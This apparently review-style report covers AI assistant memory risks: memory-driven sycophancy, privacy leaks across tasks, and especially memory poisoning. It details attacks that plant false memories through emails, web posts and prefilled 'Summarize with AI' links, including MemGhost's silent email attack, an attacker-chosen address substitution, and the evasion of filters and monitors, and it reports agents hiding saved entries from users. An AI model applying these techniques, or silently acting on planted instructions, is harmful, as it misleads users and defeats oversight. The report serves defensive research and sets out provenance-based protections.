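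Hu and colleagues found the same pattern when users made false factual claims. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting them fell from 81 without memory to 44 with Mem0. They also tested whether models would confirm a false memory when the user referred to something that was not in the store. GPT-4o mini's score on this test fell from 68 to 22, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored poorly both without memory (26) and with it (17).

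If an assistant confirms a false memory, an extractor could then save the false claim, just as it could save any other claim the assistant invents. The other agreement tests assume that the memories report the user's views correctly. If a memory wrongly attributes an advertisement's opinion to Dana, the assistant may distort an answer to please her and still fail, because she may not hold that opinion.

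Filtering memories helps less with agreement than with irrelevant use (leakage). When Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate model choose which memories to pass on, average leakage fell from 50% to 31% but agreement barely changed, perhaps because a belief about the subject of a question looks relevant to that question. A strict similarity threshold reduced leakage to 0% and agreement from 88% to 14%, but it removed so many memories that models failed 97% of the tests that required using memories, up from 20%.

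### Telling the wrong person

An assistant that writes emails and fills in forms can disclose its memories of a user to other people. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this with ten invented users, who had an average of 147 attributes in areas such as health, money and legal trouble. The models wrote messages on a user's behalf to recipients such as a landlord or a loan officer. For each task, GPT-5 had marked which attributes the message needed and which it should leave out, judging from the perspective of people with three different attitudes to privacy. The researchers scored only the attributes on which all three perspectives agreed. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so it was scored against its own judgments.

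The main score is the share of attributes that a model revealed at least once where it should not have. For GPT-5, this was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when GPT-5 wrote each message five times, because different attempts leaked different details. In one case, a message to a landlord about lease terms mentioned that the user's nursing licence had been suspended.

An attribute that has leaked once stays in the count, so GPT-5's total can rise from 0.1% to 9.6% without the model becoming more likely to leak in any one task. If each attribute had a constant 0.25% chance of leaking in each task, the expected share after 40 tasks would be 1 − (1 − 0.0025)⁴⁰, or about 9.5%. A user who sends many messages faces a real cumulative risk even if nearly every message leaks nothing.

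A separate experiment does show that a larger memory store makes leaks more likely. When the researchers kept the number of needed attributes constant and stored more that the message should leave out, GPT-5's violations rose steadily. Its messages included the needed attributes about as often as before.

All the leaked details in this test were true. A leaked false entry can cause a different kind of harm, because the recipient may believe it and act on it. If an assistant wrongly tells a landlord that Dana has two children, deleting the entry later doesn't correct what the landlord has read.

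### What accumulates over months of harmless work

Counting an agent's mistakes over time is a poor test of whether memory makes it less safe. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. An agent with memory accumulated violations as it worked through the emails in order, but so did an agent without memory. The emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse, so the work got harder for both agents.

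The researchers separated the two causes by testing saved copies of the memory with a fixed set of requests, which they call probes:

1. They let the agent process the first part of a stream of work, such as 200 emails, and froze its memory.
2. They gave it 40 probes in read-only mode, so that the probes did not change the memory.
3. They gave the same probes to the same model without memory.
4. They counted a memory-induced violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in the retrieved memories.
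5. They repeated this with longer and longer histories.

Because the probes stay the same, harder requests cannot explain a rise in violations. The researchers also shuffled the history to test whether the rise came from more sensitive material appearing late in it. The upward trend largely remained, which suggests that the amount of accumulated content matters more than its order.

Researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office. Designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50% in the invented workplaces. A design that favoured recent messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron emails were lower but followed the same pattern.

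These rates come from probes that at least one design had failed in a pilot. Randomly chosen probes showed the same upward trend at lower rates, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. An office agent that serves many people also has more opportunities to mix them up than a personal assistant with one user.

Unlike most of the other tests, this one includes both true entries used badly and entries that have become misleading. When an agent answers one patient with details from another's file, the stored record is correct. When it uses an old postal code despite a correction in the current email, the record is out of date. Another case is provenance contamination, because a summariser turned facts about two people into a general rule. It read that two employees would receive severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000, and stored this as the range for European staff.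 The agent then promised a third employee £20,000. The study's overall rates combine these kinds of failure, so they don't show how much of the harm came from each.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that can run programs on a user's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. In each of 20 tasks, the agent had saved a note about a routine such as a health check, and following the note again could expose passwords. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of harmless, unrelated developer conversations to the memory. Violations rose with the amount of added text in all seven combinations of model and software, and no agent pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other, a difference of only four tasks out of 20.

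The researchers suggest that long memories dilute safety instructions and make access to passwords seem routine. The note's origin may also matter, because the agent treats an accurate record of what it did before as an approved procedure, even though nobody approved it.

A monitor that examined the request and the retrieved memories before the agent replied caught 97% to 98% of violations in the invented workplaces. However, roughly half of its alarms were false in the medical practice, and a larger share were false in the registrar's office, so it would be better suited to triggering a second check than to blocking answers.

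### Why a planted preference lasts

A model can sometimes reject a false statement in its input because the statement conflicts with what it learned in training. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) tested when this happens by planting different kinds of content and then continuing the conversation with unrelated turns. With Llama 3.1 8B, the claim that the capital of France is Lyon had no effect in any of ten runs, either at the start or after ten turns. A planted preference, such as always recommending the programming language Python, affected all ten runs at both points, as did a planted instruction. A planted style of signing off affected nine runs at the start but only one after ten turns.

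Wang suggests that the model can check a claim about France against its training data, but has nothing to check a preference against. This would also apply to most personal facts, though the experiment did not test them. Llama learned in training that Paris is the capital of France, but it has no independent information about whether Dana lives in Lyon or has two children.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation. A preference in the prompt doesn't contradict anything, and a model is supposed to follow it, so the preference may persist because the model is following instructions, rather than failing to correct an error. Independent knowledge also doesn't always stop a model from repeating planted falsehoods. Two Qwen models made for programming kept repeating them, although they had presumably learned the capital of France.

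The test covers turns within one conversation, not memory between conversations. A stored entry should be even less likely to fade, because the system can put it back into the input each time. The test also had too few runs to rule out some fading, since ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

Asking another model to check the answer has the same limitation. Without access to Dana's own words, the checker can correct a mistake about France but not one about Dana. Across eight models, a separate check that did not see the planted content reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 37%. Wang reports that it worked better for facts than for preferences.

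### Do people prefer answers that use memory?

Benchmarks designed to find misuse of memory provide little information about how often memory helps. Lu and colleagues offer some evidence of its value, because they also tested six models without the stored preference. When the preference should have guided the answer, the models' average scores for following it were between 78 and 88 out of 100 with memory but only 11 to 16 without it, since a model can't guess most of what makes one user different from another.

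*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people like answers that draw on stored memories. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, but only one drew on stored memories about the person. Removing unreliable responses left 821 judgements.

| Condition | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
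|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly improves the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use memory where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2, memory where relevant | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5, memory where relevant | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, memory where relevant | 31% | 60% | 10% |

Memory helped more often than it hurt with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but the reverse was true with Gemini. People liked the answers less when models were encouraged to use memory whenever possible. When ten participants repeated their judgements three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

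Among comparisons with a clear preference, users chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while two automatic judges that had access to the memories chose it 67% and 81% of the time. A developer who trained an assistant using such judges could end up with one that mentions personal details more often than people want.

The results don't show how useful memory is overall. For each person, the researchers selected the 15 of 100 questions for which memory changed the answer most, and the test format doesn't capture the convenience of not having to repeat oneself over many conversations. Participants could also edit their memory profiles before the test, so false entries were probably rarer than in an ordinary memory store.

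## Memory poisoning by outside parties

Memory poisoning means deliberately planting false facts or instructions in an assistant's stored memory. The Velmora entry from Dana's evening would be an example if the page's author had added a line asking AI assistants to save it. The entry would still read the same as one stored by accident.

Many of these attacks use indirect prompt injection, in which an assistant reads text, such as an email or web page, and follows instructions in it. An ordinary injection may make the assistant leak a file or send a message, but the next conversation starts without the hostile text. If the injection makes the assistant save something to memory, the attacker has to reach the assistant only once, and deleting the email afterwards doesn't remove the saved entry.

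An outsider can poison an assistant's memory without an injection, either by getting words into the user's own message or by publishing a plausible falsehood that contains no instruction.

### Three stages

A poisoning attack has to get through three stages, and a defender can try to stop it at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The assistant reads text that an outsider controls | Often nothing, since reading email and web pages is part of its job |
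| Writing | The model or a separate extractor saves a claim or instruction from that text | The separation between what the user wants remembered and what the assistant merely read |
| Return | The system retrieves the entry for a later request, and the model relies on it | The model's judgement of whether the entry deserves trust, and the user's chance to notice it |

The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step after arrival:

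P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured these separately. The attacker controls one document that the user shares with an assistant, such as a news article or a code file, but cannot see the memory store or take part in later conversations. In 200 of the 700 cases, the false memory was meant to change what an agent does, such as where it sends files. The table gives the results for those cases as percentages. The last two columns cover later requests on a related topic.

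| Model | Saved by the model itself | Saved by a separate memory manager | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97 | 62 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 47 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 6 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67 | 59 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81 | 65 | 95 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89 | 83 | 95 | 80 |

For Claude, the product is 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 4%. For DeepSeek, it is about 67%. These are only estimates, because the lies easiest to plant may not be the ones models act on most readily. The researchers' estimates of success over the whole chain ranged from 3% to 66% for these cases.

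Nearly all of Claude's advantage comes from refusing to save the false memory. Once the entry was in its input, Claude acted on it most of the time. Claude was also much less resistant to false memories about the user's preferences or beliefs, and saved 64% of them. The memory manager retrieved the planted memory in only 13% to 18% of the agent cases when the request was unrelated to it, so a poisoned entry can go unnoticed until its subject comes up.

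The product around a model also affects how many false memories it saves. GPT-5.5 saved fewer in set-ups modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of them worked on each. They picked attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so the result shows the weakness exists in real products, but not how often a new attack would work.

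### Early demonstrations

The security researcher Johann Rehberger gave the first widely reported demonstrations of memory poisoning. In May 2024 he showed that outside content, such as a shared document or a web page, could make ChatGPT save false memories about a user. OpenAI treated this as a safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. In September 2024 he showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac app send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI closed the channel that carried the data out, but outside content could still make ChatGPT save memories.

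In February 2025 Rehberger planted false personal details in Gemini's memory through a document that the user had asked it to summarise. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. Gemini notified users when it saved something to memory, so they had a chance to catch the false entry.

### What companies have tried on real users

The best evidence of poisoning attempts outside the laboratory comes from Microsoft, whose security researchers reported in February 2026 that businesses were trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. In 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic, they found about 50 distinct prompts meant to do this, from 31 companies in 14 industries.

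The method relies on links that open a new chat with a message already filled in, a feature many assistants support. A company puts such a link behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". The message contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some companies also tried to store whole passages of marketing copy in the assistant's memory. According to Microsoft, every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group, and several came from health or finance sites, where biased advice could do serious harm. Microsoft's researchers traced the trend to free tools that add these buttons to websites and are marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

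These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved anything, or whether any later recommendation changed. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. The count could also be too low, because email traffic would not include buttons that nobody emailed.

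The evidence of memory poisoning outside tests therefore consists mainly of crude commercial attempts whose results are unknown. The more sophisticated attacks described below all took place in test environments with invented users. There seems to be no public estimate of how many people have a planted entry in their assistant's memory.

The buttons can also make source records inaccurate. If Dana clicks one on Velmora's website, the assistant receives the company's words as a message from her. A record based on who sent the message would name Dana as the source, even though she didn't write the request and may not have read it.

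### One email, no other access

Personal agents give outside parties more opportunities to poison memory, because these agents read material that their users haven't chosen to show them. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can check a user's inbox at regular intervals without being asked, so anyone who knows the user's email address can put text in front of it. It keeps its memory in plain text files that it can edit itself.

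Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested an attack on such agents that they call MemGhost. The attacker can send one email, gets no feedback, and doesn't know which model the agent uses or what is in its memory, but can practise on an imitation agent. The researchers used such an imitation to train a small model that writes the emails.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, its visible reply gave no sign of this, and the memory affected its answer to a later request in a new session. The table shows the success rates over 56 test cases, in per cent.

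| Model | Agent checks mail in the background | User asks the agent to check mail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 71 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 79 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71 | 48 |

The two Claude models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's toolkit, and the others ran in OpenClaw. MiniMax saved the false memory in 98% of those tests, but its score in the second column is low because it tended to describe its working in the reply, where the user could see what had happened. Zhang and colleagues point out that models trained to work quietly may therefore make an attack harder for the user to notice.

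Simple attacks did far worse. Five kinds of hand-written email that openly asked the agent to save something never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests developers have made progress against obvious injections, but the prompts Microsoft found might still work because they arrive as the user's own message.

The success rates probably overstate how often a typical lie would work. The researchers started with 200 false memories and kept the 108 that changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when placed directly in its memory. The 56 test cases came from those 108. The tests also began with the email already in the inbox, so spam filters could not stop it.

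Existing defences often failed. A filter that inspected incoming emails missed 92% of the attacks. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside content still saved the false memory in 49% of cases. A monitor that reviewed everything the agent had done missed 93% of attacks on OpenClaw, but only 40% of those on the agent built with Anthropic's toolkit.

Having the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done worked better. This cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 2% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and from 48% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The OpenClaw agent still saved the false memory in 68% of these tests, but its reply usually revealed the attack. The user would then have to notice and delete the entry, and the request offers no protection when the agent checks mail on its own.

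### Storing a lie and acting on it

GhostWriter, an attack described by Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, also requires only the ability to send messages. The targets were simulated office assistants that handled email and calendar invitations. Each combined one of five memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, with one of four models, which were smaller or cheaper than the strongest available. Before each attack, the assistant already had memories from five days of invented office work.

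In one example, an attacker sends the user an email falsely claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

The assistants stored the planted content in about 98% of tests, and the average activation rate, which measures how often they acted on it, was about 60%. The storage rate is less alarming than it looks because some of these systems keep nearly everything they receive, and Torres and colleagues counted an attack as stored if its content survived in memory. If a system recorded "An email from an outside address claims that the colleague has moved", that would count as a success for the attacker at this stage, even though the record would be correct. The system would fail if it then acted on the claim without checking it.

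How a system presents its memories seems to affect the activation rate. ExpeL, which stores records of earlier tasks as examples to learn from, had the lowest rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. The researchers suggest that models treat an example as less authoritative than a stated fact. But a standard prompt-injection attack, written as a forceful command, succeeded against ExpeL 92% of the time and almost never against most of the other systems.

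The wording of the planted message also affected detection. When the researchers asked a GPT model to look for prompt injections, it caught 85% of the messages written as commands but only 6% of those written as polite requests or plain false statements. A filter that looks for commands can easily miss a false statement, such as a fake change of address.

The researchers' own defence has a model judge each entry before it is saved, considering its source and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. A second check screens entries when the system retrieves them. With both checks at their strictest, average attack success fell below 12% for three of the models and to 20% for the fourth, while the quality of ordinary answers dropped only slightly. The researchers tested the defence only against attackers who didn't know about it.

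### When the memory is already poisoned

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) skips the first two stages and tests only what happens after an attacker has written to an agent's memory. Each agent started with a memory that contained a harmful rule tied to an innocent-sounding phrase. The user then made an ordinary request that included the phrase, such as "my standard performance testing procedure". An agent that followed the rule might expose passwords or switch off a security tool.

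The suite has 104 such tasks, which the agents carried out with real tools in isolated containers. A separate set of tasks hid a harmful instruction in outside content, such as an email, that the agent had to read for a legitimate purpose. The table gives percentages of tasks for six of the twelve models, all running in OpenClaw. For outside content, it shows results for the most effective of three injection styles.

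| Model | Unsafe outcome, poisoned memory | Recognised the poisoned memory as a risk | Unsafe outcome, instruction in outside content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 88 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 26 | 63 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36 | 52 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39 | 52 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58 | 27 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 67 | 8 | 37 |

GPT-5.4 never followed the instructions injected into outside content but acted unsafely on more than a third of the poisoned memories. Li and colleagues conclude that agents blindly trust what they have stored. That fits the results, but the gap may also arise because the user's own request in the memory tasks refers to the harmful rule as a normal procedure, which gives the agent some reason to think the user approves of it. An instruction injected into an email has no such support. The harmful goals also differ between the two sets of tasks.

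There are two reasons to be cautious about the scores. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, also came first, although the researchers chose it because it agreed best with people in a small pilot. Also, the published percentages for three of the models not shown here cannot come from 104 tasks but would fit 20 to 23, so those results may rest on a much smaller sample.

The researchers also tested three security plug-ins on five open models, chosen to cover a range of security levels. Across five kinds of attack, including memory poisoning, the plug-ins usually changed a model's overall score by only a few points. The largest gains were about 8 points out of 100, and some scores fell. No model with a plug-in scored close to Claude Opus 4.6 without one.

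### False reading that the user asks to keep

An attacker may not even have to ask an agent to save anything. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the MemGhost team, examined what OpenClaw agents absorb from background reading. At the time, OpenClaw ran its periodic checks in the same session as its conversation with the user, so whatever it had read while the user was away was still in its input when the user returned. The user usually saw none of it.

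The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and posted false claims there. Some posts recommended software versions with known security holes, while others promoted risky financial products or cited nonexistent scientific papers. The attacker could post and comment but had no other access to the agent, and the posts contained no instructions to it. After some unrelated tasks, the user asked the agent to save its memories, with varying degrees of insistence. The researchers then started a new session and asked a question to which the false claim was relevant.

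The next table gives the results as percentages. In the first condition, the agent read only one post, which was false. In the second, it browsed 20 posts, one of which was false.

| The user's request to save | Saved, false post alone | Misled later | Saved, one false post in 20 | Misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A casual hint | 27 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| A polite request | 40 | 24 | 18 | 11 |
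| An instruction to save everything important | 64 | 42 | 13 | 7 |
| An instruction to review the session and save useful findings | 91 | 76 | 29 | 18 |

The agents saved none of the false claims without a request from the user. But a user who says "save what you've learned today" is probably thinking of the conversation, and the agents applied the request to everything in the session. Similar errors of scope occur by accident, but here someone had planted false material in the session.

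Each percentage appears to come from 45 runs (five agents with different personalities, each tested on nine false claims), so small differences mean little. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. Letting them search the web before answering reduced the highest rate of misled answers from 76% to 42%, but the agents sometimes skipped the search or trusted the false claim anyway.

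In a separate single-session test, agreement among commenters influenced the agents more than a moderator's post did. This helps attackers because opening several accounts is easier than becoming a moderator. An agent configured to be sceptical was misled in 17% of these tests, compared with 61% for one configured to be bold.

The study used a version of OpenClaw from January 2026. In February, developers proposed a fix that removes background checks from the session's history when they produce nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the larger problem, because background reading and conversation still share a session. They suggest separating the two and labelling memories with their source, but they didn't test either remedy.

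### Do accident and attack exploit the same weakness?

In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that learn from experience, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that even harmless stored information can become unsafe when a system reuses it with more authority, or in more situations, than it originally had. This partly supports the view that poisoning is deliberate provenance contamination. On that view, accidents and attacks both depend on a missing source record, and a system that kept track of sources would stop both.

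The background-reading study is the best evidence that lies and honest mistakes contaminate memory through the same weakness. The agents could not tell whether a false post was a lie or an honest mistake, and either would have produced the same entry. A label such as "read on a social network, not confirmed" would be correct in both cases and would give a later model a reason to check. The same label would help with an advertisement for Velmora, whether or not its author wrote it with assistants in mind.

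MemGhost fits the claim less well. The agent had just fetched the email with a mail tool, so its input included information about the source, and it saved the false memory anyway. A lasting record of the source might have helped when the memory was later retrieved, but the agent first misjudged what to save, and the source was lost as a result.

Attackers can also forge a source, which rarely happens by accident. The mail interfaces that agents use typically show the sender's name but not the technical data needed to verify it. Even a verified sender may be an attacker using a colleague's hijacked account. The strictest setting of the defence that Torres and colleagues tested gives an internal contact a trust score of 0.8 out of 1 and an unknown outsider 0, so a hijacked internal account would start at 0.8. Microsoft's buttons have a similar effect without a break-in because they use the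 user's own identity.

A memory can accurately record a false claim. "On 15 April a supplier wrote that its bank details had changed" may be a correct record and still lead the agent to pay a thief. Kwon's access tests suggest that naming a source does little to make models doubt a confidently worded claim. To catch this kind of lie, the agent needs to check the claim through a channel that the attacker doesn't control, such as a call to a phone number that the company already had on file.

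The last difference is that attackers adapt to defences. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned a set of warnings against saving memories from outside content, which cut the share of false preferences and beliefs that Kimi K2.6 saved from 95% to 6%. When they adapted the attack to the warnings, the share rose to 65%. Marking outside content as untrusted worked better for Kimi, which saved 5% before the attack was adapted and 3% afterwards, but GPT-5.4 saved 70% before and 84% afterwards. Accidental contamination, such as from a pasted CV, doesn't adapt to defences, so a defence that works against it may not stop an attack.

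## Recording and enforcing the source of a memory

The pasted review and the Velmora advertisement both put a stranger's words into an assistant's memory of Dana. An accurate record of who wrote those words would expose both errors. Several research groups have designed memory systems that keep such records, and some of these systems block actions based on a doubtful source. The designs work best against outside text, such as web pages, and do much less about requests, fiction and pasted material, which reach the assistant inside the user's own messages.

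### What a source record holds

A useful record covers the five attributes of an origin (speaker, role, confidence, date and scope). It also includes a pointer to the exact words, so that a person or a program can check the entry, and a list of any earlier entries from which the system derived it.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a more detailed record. Its example is a diarist deciding whether to join a church, whose notes mix missionaries' messages, the diarist's own feelings, and an assistant's theories about what the missionaries wanted. The record labels each item as an observation, a quotation, a feeling, an interpretation, generated text or a declaration. It separates the person who vouches for the record from the person it quotes. It also separates the date of an event from the date someone wrote it down, so that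 a late diary entry about last Sunday doesn't look like a new event.

Dana's five items would have these records, all dated 3 November 2026:

| Exact words or event | Speaker | Role | Confidence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reply in French" | Dana | Request | Firm | The hotel letter |
| "As a father of two" | Unknown reviewer, pasted by Dana | Sample text | Says nothing about Dana | The trailer review |
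| "I might move to Lyon" | Dana | Statement about a plan | Tentative | Until she decides |
| Questions about caffeine and naps | Dana | Questions | No claim made | That night's conversation |
| Praise for Velmora luggage | The page's author | Advertising | Firm, but from an interested party | The page the assistant read |

Only the Lyon remark is worth keeping, but an extractor has to identify the speaker, role and scope of all five items before it can filter out the rest. A stored guess about insomnia would need its own record that names the assistant as the speaker and points to the two questions.

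### Labels, type rules and gates

A memory system can use these records in three ways. It can show the answering model a source label next to each entry and let the model decide how to use it. It can apply a type rule, under which only certain kinds of record count as facts. Or it can put a gate between the model and its tools, which is a program that checks where a memory came from before letting the model act on it.

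Even if the Velmora page were labeled "from a web page", the model might still recommend the brand. A type rule could store the page only as something the assistant read, not as a fact about Dana. A gate would let the assistant mention Velmora but block a purchase until Dana approved it.

### MEMIR: every claim points to a quotation

MEMIR, a memory system from May 2026, relies on a type rule. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, describe how it works:

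1. Software groups the turns of a conversation into pages and cuts each page into spans, which are verbatim pieces of the original text.
2. The system picks out cues that will help with later searches. A cue can be the name of a thing ("Lyon"), a time or an event.
3. A model writes claims, such as "Dana might move to Lyon". The limit is 12 claims per page, or 18 for very long conversations.
4. Every cue and claim must point to at least one span. In symbols, ∅ ≠ supp(x) ⊆ S, where supp(x) is the set of spans that support item x and S is the set of all spans.
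5. For a new question, the system searches by keyword and by meaning. A search can hit a span, a cue or a claim, but the system replaces each hit with the claims linked to it and discards any hit that has none.
6. After a further ranking, a model selects up to 6 claims (10 for very long conversations). The answering model receives them with their supporting spans, and with an instruction to reply "insufficient evidence" if they don't answer the question.

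In step 5, each search adds 1/(k + rank) to an item's score, where k is a constant. A claim's score is the sum of the scores of all the items that led to it. Suppose k is 60 and the span "I might move to Lyon" comes first in the keyword search and third in the search by meaning. The span scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. If the claim itself comes second in the search by meaning, that adds 1/62, bringing the claim's total to about 0.048. A claim therefore ranks higher when several pieces of evidence match the question, whether or not they show that it is true.

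The main benefit for provenance is that the original words accompany the claim. If the model that wrote the claim dropped "might", the answering model could still see it in the span.

However, the rule in step 4 requires a claim to point to a span, but the span does not have to support the claim. "Dana is a father of two" could point to the pasted review and pass. MEMIR's claim-writing prompt may even encourage this error, because it instructs the model to avoid claims built around verbs such as "said", "asked" or "shared" and to write the underlying fact instead. This discourages the accurate claim, "Dana shared a review by a father of two". The prompt does exclude requests that contain no concrete fact, which might keep out "reply in French".

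Jin and colleagues tested MEMIR on two benchmarks. BEAM-100K has 400 questions about 20 conversations of about 100,000 tokens each, and LoCoMo has 1,540 questions about 10 long dialogues. The table shows the scores, out of 100, that a judge model gave to GPT-4.1 mini's answers.

| Test | MEMIR | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| BEAM-100K, average of ten categories | 48.26 | 40.68 (SimpleMem) |
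| BEAM-100K, contradictory statements | 32.3 | 20.6 (SimpleMem) |
| BEAM-100K, questions it should decline | 37.5 | 25.0 (NEMORI) |
| LoCoMo, single facts | 89.5 | 87.4 (SimpleMem) |
| LoCoMo, dates and times | 84.6 | 80.7 (SimpleMem) |
| LoCoMo, open-domain questions | 61.9 | 60.4 (MemoryOS) |
| LoCoMo, multi-hop questions | 70.2 | 74.8 (NEMORI) |

MEMIR led in all ten BEAM-100K categories. But on LoCoMo's multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, it ranked behind four other systems, and it still trailed two when GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. Jin and colleagues suggest that MEMIR organises evidence well but leaves the answering model to combine claims. Performance depends heavily on the model, and MEMIR's BEAM-100K average fell to about 30 with the smaller Qwen3-14B. The low score on questions it should decline also shows that the instruction to reply "insufficient evidence"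 often failed.

Both benchmarks grade answers but don't check source records. The gains are evidence that claims with quotations help a model find facts, but they don't measure how often MEMIR attributes a statement to the wrong person.

### Keeping guesses apart from sourced facts

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, August 2026) describes a system that gives every item a fixed creation time, a pointer to its evidence and an origin, which can be "inferred". Zhu and Wu work for the company that develops the system. The system keeps what it read directly from chats, files and other sources separate from what it inferred, and it can revise an inference without changing the sourced facts. The guess that Dana has insomnia would therefore stay marked as inferred.

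The weak point is the other category, factual memory. Zhu and Wu treat material read directly from a source as true unless the source changes. Dana pasted the review into her chat, so a system that followed this rule literally would class the details about the reviewer's children as factual memory.

A separate store holds the user's profile and lasting preferences. In one passage, Zhu and Wu write that fixed rules build this store from notes the user has curated, so it cannot drift from what the user wrote. Elsewhere they describe a language model distilling it from conversations and files, which would reintroduce extraction errors. If the first description is right, the store is very safe but may be nearly empty for most people, since the ChatGPT users Dash and colleagues studied seldom asked it to remember anything.

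The system also lets a model cite only items it opened during the search, and the model must decline to answer if it can't support each claim by citing one of them. Zhu and Wu conclude that this structurally excludes fabrication, which is too strong. Software can check that the model opened an item, but deciding whether the item supports the answer takes judgement. An answer that cited a stored entry reading "Dana is a father of two" would pass both checks.

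Zhu and Wu's comparison with other memory systems is useful because it shows where source information disappears. If Dana says that she has decided against Lyon, the systems differ in what they do with the old entry:

| System | What happens to the old entry | Source information left |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Overwritten or deleted | None |
| Memobase | Overwritten in a profile field | None, because it also deletes the original messages |
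| Mastra | Rewritten as part of a running log | None after the rewrite |
| Hindsight | Merged, with the newest version winning | Link from the fact to its source |
| Supermemory | Linked to the new entry by a model's judgement | The original piece of text |
| Zep | Marked as no longer valid | Links to the original episodes |
| Agent Zero Memory | Kept alongside the new entry | Origin, time and pointer to evidence |

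This is a vendor's account of its competitors, so the details may be unkind to them.

The accuracy results do not show that source records matter much for benchmark questions. Agent Zero Memory answered 95.6% of LongMemEval's 500 questions correctly, against 94.87% for Mastra, a difference of about four questions. Yet Mastra, according to Zhu and Wu, keeps no source information after a rewrite. They also did not test their system with any of its three stores removed, so it is unclear what contributed to its score.

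### How labels spread when entries merge

Type rules govern what counts as a fact, but an agent can also do harm by acting on text it never treats as a fact. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from permission to use it in a later decision. Information-flow control is a long-established security technique for enforcing that distinction. Software labels each piece of data by how far to trust it, and passes the label on to anything computed from it.

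*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to memory in a system called PPMF. Each memory has six fields: its content, source, trust level, history of changes, risk labels, and a flag for material derived from outside. The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The platform sets these fields, so a model can't raise a memory's trust level by writing "the user confirmed this" in its text.

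When the system merges entries, each claim gets at most the trust level of its least trusted source:

trust(claim) ≤ the lowest trust level among the sources that support the claim

Suppose Dana mentions that she needs a suitcase, and a model merges this with the Velmora page into "Dana needs a suitcase and wants a Velmora". The need for a suitcase rests on her message alone, so it keeps the level "user history". The wish for a Velmora rests partly on the web page, so it drops to "external". The gate then compares these levels with the level the agent's action requires. Reading requires "external" or higher, and navigation requires "user history". Purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects require "user-confirmed". The assistant can use both claims in an answer, but neither is enough for it to buy a suitcase until Dana confirms the purchase.

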